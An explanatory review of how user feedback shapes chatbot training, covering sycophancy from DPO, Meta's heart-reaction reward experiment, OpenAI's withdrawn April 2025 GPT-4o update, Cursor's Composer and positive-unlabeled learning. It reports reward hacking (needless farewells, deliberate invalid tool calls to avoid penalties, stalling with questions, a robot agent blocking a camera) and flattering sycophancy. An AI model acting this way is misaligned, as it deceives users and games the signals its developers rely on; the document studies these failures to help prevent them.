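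Preference training can also increase sycophancy when the judgments don't favour it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked OLMo 3 factual questions and then challenged its correct answers. The model gave in 12% of the time before preference training with DPO and 32% afterwards. The training data contained no example of a chatbot abandoning a correct answer under pressure. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. The statistic that Shapira and colleagues use to measure bias would be strongly negative for such pairs.

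The cause seems to be which models wrote the responses. In about half the data, the preferred response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model wrote better answers but was 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. Blank and colleagues trained 15 new models on responses from different pairs of source models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%.

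The researchers removed up to 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs, choosing those that most resembled the unwanted change inside the model, but this had little effect. Six other training methods, including KTO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Training the model only to imitate the preferred responses produced less than half the increase, so the contrast between the two writers mattered more than the preferred responses.

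This result is consistent with the reweighting formula but not with the usual explanation for the gap. If one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio of the first model's probability for a response to the second's. That reward is high for anything the first model does more often than the second, including giving in to pressure, even if no annotator saw an example of it.

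User feedback could contain a similar contrast. If most of a company's approvals came from one version of its chatbot and most of its disapprovals from another, training might pass on habits of the first version that users never judged. Blank and colleagues didn't test this, and all the models they trained were small. To find out how much of a chatbot's sycophancy comes from user feedback, a company would have to train the same model with and without the reward based on that feedback and compare the results.

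## Two deployments: Meta's Love reactions and ChatGPT's thumbs

In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to a reward model of heart reactions. They randomly assigned users of Meta AI, the company's general-purpose chatbot, to one of the three. They measured hearts, tone and helpfulness, not sycophancy, but the design lets them attribute differences between the versions to the heart reward. OpenAI published no such comparison for the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025. That update is useful because many people outside the company saw the resulting behaviour and objected to it.

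### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users could press and hold a message to leave a heart, and could also give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and correlated with long-term satisfaction. They measured long-term satisfaction by retention, meaning whether a new user was still active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. They related retention to how often people used each reaction on their first day, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they wrote and images they requested.

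The last column of the table applies the results to an invented user who would otherwise have a 30% chance of staying.

| First-day reaction | Odds of staying, for each 10-point rise in its rate | Chance of staying, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | × 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | × 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | × 0.93 | 28.5% |

Love reactions had the strongest positive correlation with users staying, which is partly why the researchers chose them. Meta trained its reward model without thumbs-down, even though thumbs-down predicted leaving almost as strongly as Love reactions predicted staying.

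The correlations compare people rather than responses. Someone who arrives enthusiastic about chatbots may send more hearts and also come back more often, whatever the chatbot says. Before rewarding responses that earn hearts, a company would need to know whether those responses make their readers more likely to return, and the figures don't show that.

A Love reaction is easy to interpret, but it is hard to tell what the lack of one means. Han and colleagues nevertheless gave responses without one the label 0, which they defined as negative feedback.

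### What the reward model learned

After resampling, the training set contained one million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. Each example consisted of the response, the prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The researchers used these examples to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

Love reactions were concentrated in conversations that involved bonding with the AI, recommendations or personal writing. Users often left one as they were finishing a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The trained reward model accordingly gave high scores to farewells and to warm, encouraging messages. One of the highest-scoring messages ended, "Take care of yourself and know you're loved."

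Users also gave hearts to factual answers that they perceived as correct. Even so, the reward model learned little about accuracy from the 100,000 positive reactions that a live chatbot's users had supplied. It was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues reasonably concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

The reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely send a Love reaction after being refused. The researchers tried removing such examples with a simple safety classifier, but this helped only slightly. They then left the data mostly unfiltered and used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias. More complete feedback might not have fixed this, since a user who wanted help with something harmful may be dissatisfied with a correct refusal.

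### Predicting hearts in live tests

Before using the reward model in training, Han and colleagues checked whether it could predict how a new chatbot would perform with users. They took ten earlier versions that Meta had already tried in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. None had been directly optimised for hearts. The reward model scored each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had recorded.

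With only ten versions, a standard 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship was strong even allowing for chance. Meta could therefore estimate a model's effect on hearts before releasing it. The researchers recommend this as a release check, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, and warn that using it alone would give too much weight to positive tone.

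The result is weak evidence about satisfaction, because the heart rate also depends on how readily satisfied users react. Suppose all ten versions satisfied 70% of users, but some had a warmer tone that made satisfied users more likely to send hearts. A reward model that detected warmth could predict the heart rates perfectly, even though satisfaction was the same for all ten. Testing whether the score predicts satisfaction would require surveying a random sample of users, including those who never send hearts.

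### Training three versions

The chatbot was a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Han and colleagues trained it with rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, the first two based on annotators' comparisons. The helpfulness and safety weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the heart weight was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

Each reward had its own prompts. On the prompts reserved for Love reactions, training selected the response with the highest Love score out of four, so no helpfulness score counted against an unnecessary goodbye. Only the KL penalty and what the model learned from the helpfulness and safety prompts could limit these goodbyes.

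The researchers then tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in average heart score before release | — | +18% | +33% |
| Change in live heart rate | — | +9.7% | +28% |
| 95% interval for that change | — | 0.7% to 18.7% | 19% to 37% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
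| Unsafe responses on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts received more of them. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers randomised users but calculated the intervals as if every prompt were independent, and one person who often sends hearts can contribute many prompts. This is unlikely to matter for the aggressive version, whose gain is large, but a wider interval for the moderate version's gain might include zero.

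The percentages also make the gain look larger than it was in absolute terms. Per million responses, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version about 1,280. The extra 280 hearts give no direct information about the roughly 998,700 responses that still received none.

Higher satisfaction cannot easily explain all of the extra hearts. If every satisfied user were equally likely to send a heart, 28% more hearts would require 28% more satisfied users, which is impossible if more than 78% were already satisfied at baseline. Some of the increase could instead come from a style that encourages satisfied people to react. A real improvement in satisfaction is also possible, since the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where a warmer tone may well be part of what people want, but the test does not separate these explanations.

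The annotator-trained reward model scored the moderate version about 4% lower on helpfulness than the baseline, and the aggressive version about 16% lower. These percentages are hard to interpret because such models have no fixed zero, so the differences in points are more informative. If the scores work as they do in the Bradley-Terry model, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 means they would prefer the baseline's about 52% of the time. The loss was therefore noticeable but not drastic. It is also a prediction of annotators' judgments on a fixed set of prompts, as live users did not rate helpfulness.

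Both trained versions gave unsafe responses slightly more often than the baseline and refused harmless requests slightly less often, but safety did not worsen steadily as the heart weight increased. Han and colleagues found that the heart and safety rewards tended to conflict, which fits the reward model's low scores for refusals.

### Goodbyes and missing questions

Most visibly, responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length barely changed. The researchers had checked beforehand that the heart score was only weakly correlated with length, because responses often grow longer in training when the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

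The chatbot also began ending conversations, most often when a prompt was unclear. In one example, a user said hello and the trained version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Both trained versions also ended responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did.

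This is reward hacking, raising the reward in ways its designers did not intend. In the log, people sent hearts as they said goodbye, because the conversation had gone well and was over. The reward model learned to associate goodbyes with hearts, and the chatbot trained with it said goodbye in conversations that had barely started.

The goodbyes probably contributed few of the extra hearts directly. Per million responses, the aggressive version produced about 20,800 more messages containing "bye" than the baseline. If these messages earned hearts at twice the average rate, as goodbyes did in the training data, they would account for about 21 of the 280 additional hearts. Unwanted goodbyes presumably earned fewer hearts than that. Most of the gain must have come from something else, and the cheerful tone is the obvious candidate.

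Shorter conversations could also have contributed. Meta measured hearts per response, so if conversations shrank from ten responses to eight and the number of hearts stayed the same, the rate would rise by 25%. Hearts per user would avoid this problem. Retention would also have been informative, since Meta had used it to justify choosing hearts, but the published results give only the heart rate.

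Han and colleagues found that trying several weights limited the problem effectively, and they saw no repeated goodbyes in the moderate version. They suggest that future training could reward hearts only when a response also scores well for helpfulness. That should rule out most needless farewells, but it would do less when two answers are equally helpful and the tone of one attracts more hearts.

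### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI updates ChatGPT by testing many adjustments separately and combining the promising ones. The April update to GPT-4o, then the default model, combined the new reward signal from thumbs votes with changes to memory, more recent data and other adjustments. It reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

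OpenAI's explanation became more cautious over the following days. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer post on 2 May, it gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had likely amplified the shift. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

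A new reward can outweigh an old one even if the old one is unchanged. But OpenAI has not published the weight it gave each reward or said what the primary signal measured, so outsiders cannot work out how much the thumbs feedback contributed.

Before the release, the company ran offline tests, had experienced staff try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The offline tests generally looked good and the A/B test was favourable, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The A/B test's measures included thumbs, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the company was partly judging the update by the same kind of feedback that had helped train it.

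*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH performed best in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. This stage resembles best-of-N selection applied to whole models, because the company generates several candidates and keeps the one users seem to like most.

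The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI said that hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some thought the model felt "slightly off" and worried about its tone. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to continue conversations and too effusive in validating users, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. In both accounts, the company had a warning from people who had used the model, but released the update because users in the test had liked it.

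Complaints began right after the release. One user mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What the thumbs-down button could not prevent

The new signal included thumbs-down votes, so OpenAI had explicit disapproval to train on, though that did not prevent the failure. OpenAI observed that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a response without one wasn't necessarily good, because someone who enjoys flattery has no reason to vote against it.

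Missing votes may not have been the main problem. Only some users vote, but return rates in an A/B test cover everyone in it, including people who never press a button. If HH did bring more people back, its good results were not just an effect of who chose to vote. Many users apparently liked the flattering version, at least at first, and a complete record of their reactions might still have favoured it. But an average can be favourable even when a minority strongly dislikes the change, and the people who complained in public may have belonged to such a minority.

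The higher return rate also undermines Meta's reason for choosing Love reactions. Han and colleagues treated retention as evidence of long-term satisfaction, but OpenAI employees say users were more likely to return daily with a version of ChatGPT that the company withdrew within days.

The episode also does not show that thumbs made ChatGPT sycophantic in the first place. The version restored after the rollback, released in late March and known as GG, also had a reputation for flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included GG. The April signal therefore cannot explain all of the problem. But OpenAI said in its first post that it taught its models using signals such as thumbs. It did not say when it had started, so user approval may have influenced earlier versions too.

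According to the same report, OpenAI's teams concluded internally that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's public posts are less definite, and the company has published no experiment to support the conclusion.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to change how it collected and used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before general release. Most of these changes concern how OpenAI decides whether to release a model, and only the first directly concerns how it trains on feedback.

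OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) stated that the company had "changed how we use feedback" but gave no technical details. OpenAI said it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, and that it also tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning showed that ChatGPT was useful to them. Going by the employees' account, HH would have done well on the daily measure.

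Three days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a more direct correction. The company scored responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used that score as a reward signal in training. On an offline test where lower is better, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

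Those live figures came from a random sample of responses, so they included conversations in which nobody had voted. This avoids one of the main weaknesses of thumbs data. But the training rewarded the model for low sycophancy scores, and the card does not state whether a different method graded the tests. If both used the same method, the tests could also have missed any kind of flattery that the scoring missed in training.

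OpenAI continued to learn from users. GPT-5 included a router, which decides whether a prompt goes to the fast model or the slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included how often users preferred responses and when they manually switched models. User preferences play a narrower role in choosing a model than in rewarding the wording of each answer, but a router could still learn to send people to whichever model pleases them more.

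Commercial pressure to please users also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people found GPT-5 cold after GPT-4o. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue such goals through product design and the choice of which model to release, even if it trains no reward model on thumbs-up ratings.

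OpenAI has since broadened its tests. In October 2025 it worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve responses to people in distress, and published tests comparing the August and October versions of its default model. For *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI measured factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as inaccurate. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two models, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on these conversations than its predecessor.

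This is a sensible use of negative feedback, because a flag identifies a specific fault that another system can check against outside sources. But users flag only the errors they notice. OpenAI added prompts on medical, legal and financial questions, where a missed error could do the most damage.

### Coding assistants

Programmers give clearer negative feedback than most chatbot users, because they reject suggestions or rewrite the code. The simplest case is Cursor's autocomplete tool, whose reward penalizes each rejected suggestion. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described extending the approach to Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code.

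The reward for Cursor's Composer model depends on how users respond to its work, usually within an hour. Cursor collects these responses, updates the model, checks it against coding tests and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which might have reduced complaints. Cursor published no margins of error, but unlike an increase in Love reactions, these results include a fall in recorded disapproval.

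Even with plenty of negative feedback, Composer's training produced two kinds of reward hacking. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had begun to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because it never received a negative reward for those calls.

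Training can produce this without rewarding a broken call. On a hard task, most genuine attempts fail and receive negative rewards, so training makes the model more likely to give responses that avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. This was possible because software can detect an invalid call automatically, but no comparable check can identify a user who disliked an answer but gave no feedback.

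The second problem was that Composer could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a clarifying question. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and nothing in the reward discouraged excessive questions. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply, which Cursor noticed through monitoring, and it changed the reward. Meta's chatbot asked fewer questions after training, because users tended to send hearts when conversations ended. In both cases, training changed how often the model asked questions for reasons unrelated to whether users needed them.

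Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users want to finish their work and will object. Their argument is plausible for code that fails to run, but the ChatGPT update shows that it doesn't hold for flattery.

GitHub uses acceptance differently for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict the change a programmer will want to make next. It first trained the model to imitate recorded editing sessions, but found that this could not explicitly teach the model what made a suggestion bad. GitHub then added reinforcement learning, using a large reasoning model to grade suggestions. Developers regularly update the grader's criteria for unhelpful edits. GitHub uses programmers' reactions at the end, in A/B tests that compare how often they accept or hide suggestions.

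GitHub's results show how an approval rate can rise without more approvals. The table gives each release's change from the version it replaced. The last column multiplies the first two changes, assuming the acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accepted.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Implied number of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
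| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | No change |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

The May and November models had higher acceptance rates mainly because they showed fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted no more of them in total. Showing fewer suggestions still helped people who had complained about interruptions. But a company that looked only at acceptance rates might wrongly conclude that the model had become much better at predicting edits.

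### Comparing the cases

The deployments differ both in how much disapproval they recorded and in how well they isolate the effect of user feedback.

| Deployment | Disapproval used in training | Can the published results isolate the effect of user feedback? | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | None; silence counted as 0 | Yes, only the weight on hearts differed | Researchers read responses and counted goodbyes |
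| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs-down | No, several changes arrived together | Testers' doubts, then public complaints |
| Composer | Removed edits and complaints | No, Cursor compared whole versions | Cursor monitored how often the agent edited code |

Meta's experiment is the best evidence that training on approval changes a chatbot's behaviour, because users were randomly assigned to versions whose training was otherwise identical. The heart reward caused a warmer tone and unnecessary goodbyes, but the results don't show whether users were more satisfied or benefited from their conversations. Meta also published no version trained on the same reactions plus thumbs-down, so it is unknown how much of the problem came from treating silence as dislike.

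The ChatGPT update is weaker evidence about causes than the Meta case, because OpenAI can't attribute the sycophancy to one change. It is stronger evidence about consequences, because testers and the public independently recognised the sycophancy as a fault and OpenAI agreed. Daily use reportedly rose too, so users were probably approving of something that did not serve them. Adding votes from users who usually give no feedback would not reliably correct that.

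Composer's broken tool calls are the clearest example of a failure caused by missing negatives, because restoring those negatives fixed it. Meta's reward model had a similar gap on a far larger scale, but its developers could not tell which of the 900,000 examples labelled 0 came from dissatisfied users.

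## Correcting for missing negatives with positive-unlabeled learning

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains models on logs like Meta's without treating a lack of feedback as dislike. The problem of missing negatives predates chatbots. Jain and colleagues give the example of a social network where users can "like" a product but can't record a dislike.

Most PU methods assume constant propensity, meaning that every satisfying response is equally likely to receive approval. Under this assumption, they can estimate what the missing negatives would have contributed to training. But if satisfied users are more likely to record approval for some styles than others, the correction can leave the ranking as wrong as before.

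### Dividing by the labelling rate

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) starts from an ordinary classifier that separates labelled examples from unlabelled ones, which for feedback data is the naive reward model. If propensity is constant, e equals the labelling rate c for every response, and dividing the classifier's score by c recovers r, as in the earlier example.

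They also describe a correction to the training data. Approved responses keep the label 1. Each silent response enters the data twice, as a positive with weight w and as a negative with weight 1 − w, where w is the probability that its user was satisfied:

w = ((1 − c) / c) × score / (1 − score)

With c = 0.02 and a score of 0.016, w is 0.80, so a response with no feedback counts as 0.80 of a positive example and 0.20 of a negative one.

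Elkan and Noto tested both corrections on protein records. They used 2,453 records from a specialised database as labelled positives and 4,906 from a general database as unlabelled examples. They knew from earlier work that 348 of the unlabelled records belonged in the specialised database. A classifier trained on the true labels was 96.0% accurate, compared with 95.7% for weighting and 95.0% for dividing. The corrections recovered nearly all the missing information, but the task suited them because a classifier could tell almost all the relevant proteins from the rest. User satisfaction is harder to predict because two people can disagree about the same answer.

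### Estimating the loss without negatives

In 2014, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to estimate a classifier's error rate without any labelled negatives. Their formula uses the class prior, written π, which is the share of all responses that satisfied the user. The error rate has two parts:

error = π × (share of satisfying responses rejected) + (1 − π) × (share of unsatisfying responses accepted)

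A company can estimate the first part from approvals because, under constant propensity, the approved responses are a random sample of the satisfying ones. It can't observe the second part directly, but it can count all the responses the classifier accepts and subtract the satisfying ones among them.

Suppose 70% of responses satisfied users, and the classifier accepts 69% of all responses but rejects 10% of the approved ones. It must then accept 90% of the satisfying responses, or 63% of all responses. The other 6% it accepts are unsatisfying. Adding the 7% that are satisfying but rejected gives an error rate of 13%.

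Training requires a loss that changes smoothly with the scores, and not every loss works in this formula. In a test on handwritten digits where 90% of the examples were positive, du Plessis and colleagues found that the popular hinge loss produced a classifier that called everything positive. It was wrong 9.9% of the time on zeros and sevens, compared with 1.8% for a loss that met the formula's symmetry condition. A more general formula followed in 2015, and Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, build on it. With the naive reward model's logarithmic loss, it becomes

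loss = π × A + C − π × B

- A is the average of −log p over approved responses.
- C is the average of −log(1 − p) over all responses.
- B is the average of −log(1 − p) over approved responses.

The first term falls as approved responses score higher. C treats every response as a failure, including the satisfying ones, which make up a share π of the total. We can use the approved responses to estimate the satisfying ones' contribution to C as π × B, and subtracting it leaves only the loss on unsatisfying responses.

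For example, suppose a model scores every satisfying response 0.9 and every unsatisfying one 0.2. If 70% of responses are satisfying, C is 0.7 × 2.30 + 0.3 × 0.22, or 1.68, and π × B is 0.7 × 2.30, or 1.61. The difference, 0.07, is what the unsatisfying responses contributed to C.

If all the data come from one feedback log and c is 2%, each approval represents 50 satisfied users on average, 49 of whom stayed silent. The formula counts the approval as 50 positives and subtracts 49 negatives, which cancels the 49 zeros that the silent users added.

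### When a flexible model memorises the approvals

The subtraction creates a new problem because the loss now includes −log(1 − p) with a minus sign, so it can fall without limit as the score p of an approved response approaches 1. A simple model can raise these scores only by also raising the scores of similar silent responses, which increases C, but a flexible model can memorise the approved responses, score them near 1 and score everything else near 0.

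Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small neural network to tell even digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. Its training loss fell below zero, which is impossible for the true loss. On new digits, it did better at first than a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd labelled examples, but it ended up worse.

Their solution uses the fact that C − π × B estimates the loss on unsatisfying responses, which can't be negative:

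loss = π × A + max(0, C − π × B)

The training algorithm calculates the difference on small batches of data. When the difference falls too far below zero, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the memorising. Of the three networks, the one trained this way had the lowest loss on new digits. The non-negative formula slightly overestimates the loss on average, but for a given classifier this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

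A reward model with billions of parameters can memorise far more than this network could, so a PU loss for chatbot feedback would need a similar safeguard. The floor at zero is only a partial safeguard, because a model can overfit while the difference is still positive.

When the assumptions do hold, a large amount of unlabelled data can be worth more than a small number of real negatives. Kiryo and colleagues give a condition for this, based on theoretical limits on each method's error:

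π / √(number of positives) + 1 / √(number of unlabelled examples) < (1 − π) / √(number of negatives)

With 100,000 hearts, 900,000 silent responses and 70% of users satisfied, the comparison favours positive-unlabeled learning up to about 8,400 negatives, and ordinary training on positives and negatives beyond that. This is only a rough guide, since the theory applies only to models of limited flexibility. But a company with millions of users could plausibly collect 8,400 reliable negatives, and it could use them without assuming constant propensity.

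### One feedback log or two samples

Du Plessis and Kiryo both assume that the positives and the unlabelled examples come from separate samples, and that the unlabelled sample represents all responses. In a chatbot's feedback log, users label some of the responses in a single sample. The silent responses that remain contain fewer satisfying ones than the whole log did:

satisfying share of silent responses = π × (1 − c) / (1 − c × π)

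If π is 70% and c is 2%, the share is 69.6%, so calculating C from the silent responses alone makes little difference. If half of all satisfied users recorded approval, the share would fall to 54%, and that calculation would seriously distort the loss.

Wang and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of PU algorithms found that researchers had often tested two-sample methods on single-log data without adjusting for the difference. In the evaluation's image tests, these methods became less accurate as the number of labelled positives rose, even though extra labels should help. The remedy is to put the labelled positives back into the pool when calculating C. On one version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, this raised accuracy from 80% to 86% for the unbiased method and from 82% to 86% for the non-negative method.

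Resampled feedback needs the opposite treatment. Only about 0.1% of Meta's responses received a heart, so the responses without one were almost a representative sample of the whole log. Responses with hearts made up 10% of the training set, so adding all of them to the pool would overcount satisfying responses. If 70% of responses in the log satisfied users, the share in the pool would be 73%.

Wang and colleagues compared 17 PU methods on four datasets. No method was best in every case, and some of the early, simple ones did well. They also found that many methods had relied on labelled negatives to choose their settings, even though PU learning is meant for data without them. On CIFAR-10, a method called Holistic-PU reached 82% accuracy when the researchers chose its settings using true labels, but only 50%, no better than guessing, when they used an accuracy estimate based on positives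 and unlabelled data. A company that collects only hearts could not use true labels to choose the settings.

### Estimating the class prior

All these methods need either c or π. The overall approval rate equals c × π, so knowing one gives the other, but the log alone doesn't determine either.

Suppose a log contains equal numbers of two kinds of response, with approval rates of 1.6% and 1.2%. Even if propensity is a constant c, any value of c from 1.6% to 100% fits the log equally well. If c is 1.6%, the first kind satisfied everyone and π is 87.5%. If c is 100%, every satisfied user recorded approval and π is only 1.4%.

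Estimating c therefore requires another assumption. If the model can recognise some kind of response that satisfies everyone, the approval rate for that kind is c, and so is the highest score in the log. Elkan and Noto prefer to average the scores of the approved responses, because a maximum depends on a single example and so is noisy. But their proof assumes that every approved response is certain to be positive. For a chatbot, this would mean that anyone who received an approved response would have liked it.

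If the two kinds of response actually satisfied 80% and 60% of users and c was 2%, both methods would overestimate satisfaction:

| Method | Estimate of c | Estimated share of users satisfied | Corrected score of the better kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 2.0% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Highest score | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.00 |
| Average score of approved responses | 1.4% | 98% | 1.12 |

The size of this error depends on how much users disagree, which the log doesn't record. Asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied would give π directly, provided they answered.

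Du Plessis and colleagues worked out what a wrong value does to a classifier that gives yes-or-no answers. If the true prior is π and the company uses a guess g, training produces the classifier that would be best if the prior were

(2g − π) / (2g − 2π + 1)

| True share of satisfying responses | Company's guess | Share the classifier is suited to |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% | 91% |
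| 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 79% |
| 20% | 40% | 43% |
| 20% | 10% | 0% |

The method fails when the estimated share of positive examples is half the true share or less, because the best classifier then labels every example negative. Overestimating the share does less harm when most examples are positive, which is encouraging for companies whose chatbots usually satisfy people.

A reward model also has to rank responses, and for ranking, overestimating the prior is more dangerous than underestimating it. With the logarithmic loss, a wrong prior multiplies every ideal score by g/π, the guessed prior divided by the true one. This preserves the ranking as long as all the scores stay below 1. If the true prior is 70% and the company guesses 90%, a response that satisfies 80% of users and one that satisfies 95% both get the maximum score, so the model no longer ranks the better one higher.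 A guess that is too low lowers all the scores but keeps them in order.

### The plain and flattering answers, corrected

If propensity is constant, the naive reward model's ideal ranking is already correct, so the correction can improve only the scale of the scores. Whether that affects the policy depends on how the company turns scores into rewards. If the reward is the logarithm of the score, dividing by c subtracts the same amount from every reward and the ideal policy stays the same. If the reward is the log-odds and c = 0.02, the correction widens the reward gap between a response that satisfies 80% of users and one that satisfies 60% from 0.29 to 0.98, so training favours the better response more strongly. A corrected scale also helps a company choose a minimum score or combine satisfaction with other rewards.

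The earlier example of a plain and a flattering answer breaks the assumption, because satisfied users approve of the flattering one four times as readily. Suppose the log contains equal numbers of each. On average, 70% of users are satisfied and 1.6% record approval, so the average labelling rate is 0.016 / 0.7, or 0.0229. Dividing by this rate gives the corrected scores:

| Answer | Users satisfied | Naive score | Corrected score |
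|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.35 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.024 | 1.05 |

Even with the correct class prior, the calculation still ranks the answers incorrectly and gives the flattering answer a "probability" of satisfying a user that exceeds 1.

Replacing the division with the three-part loss does not help. Flattering answers make up 43% of the satisfying responses but 75% of the approved ones. Because the formula uses approved responses to represent all satisfying ones, it subtracts too much loss for flattering answers and too little for plain ones. The unbiased loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the flattering answer's score approaches 1. The non-negative version stops the loss from falling indefinitely but still gives the flattering answer the higher score.

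When a score is above 1, the company can at least tell that something is wrong. If a survey had shown that 70% of users were satisfied, the company could conclude that propensity was not constant. Without a survey, it might take c from the highest score, 0.024. The corrected scores would then be 0.33 and 1.00, and their average, 67%, would be close to the true 70%. The overall satisfaction figure would therefore look sensible even though the ranking was backwards.

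### Early uses in simulated robotics

Researchers applied PU learning to reward models for simulated robots before anyone tried it on chatbot feedback. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) starts from a method that trains a classifier to tell an expert's demonstrations from a learning agent's attempts. The agent earns a higher reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. The standard version labels every attempt as a failure, much as a naive reward model counts silence as failure. As the agent improves, many of its attempts succeed, and the classifier can then tell them from the demonstrations only by irrelevant details of the image.

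Xu and Denil treated the attempts as unlabelled and trained the classifier with Kiryo's non-negative loss. They tested it on a walking task and two robot-arm tasks, lifting an object and stacking one cube on another. All the methods did well at walking. In the lifting task, the PU version learned faster than the standard method and came close to the expert. In the stacking task, it fell short of the best possible performance but beat the standard method by a wide margin.

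The classifiers' outputs on unseen demonstrations help explain the difference. During the lifting task, the standard classifier recognised fewer and fewer of these demonstrations as successes, although it still recognised the ones it had trained on. The PU classifier recognised both the unseen and the training demonstrations throughout.

Xu and Denil also used PU learning to stop an agent from exploiting mistakes in a reward model. In the stacking task, one agent learned to block the camera's view of all the objects, because the reward model gave high scores to the resulting images. They trained a second classifier to recognise situations where the reward model was reliable, and set the reward to zero elsewhere. This classifier's positive examples were the situations used to train the reward model, not successful attempts. In the lifting task, an agent trained with this correction did about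 as well as one trained on the true reward.

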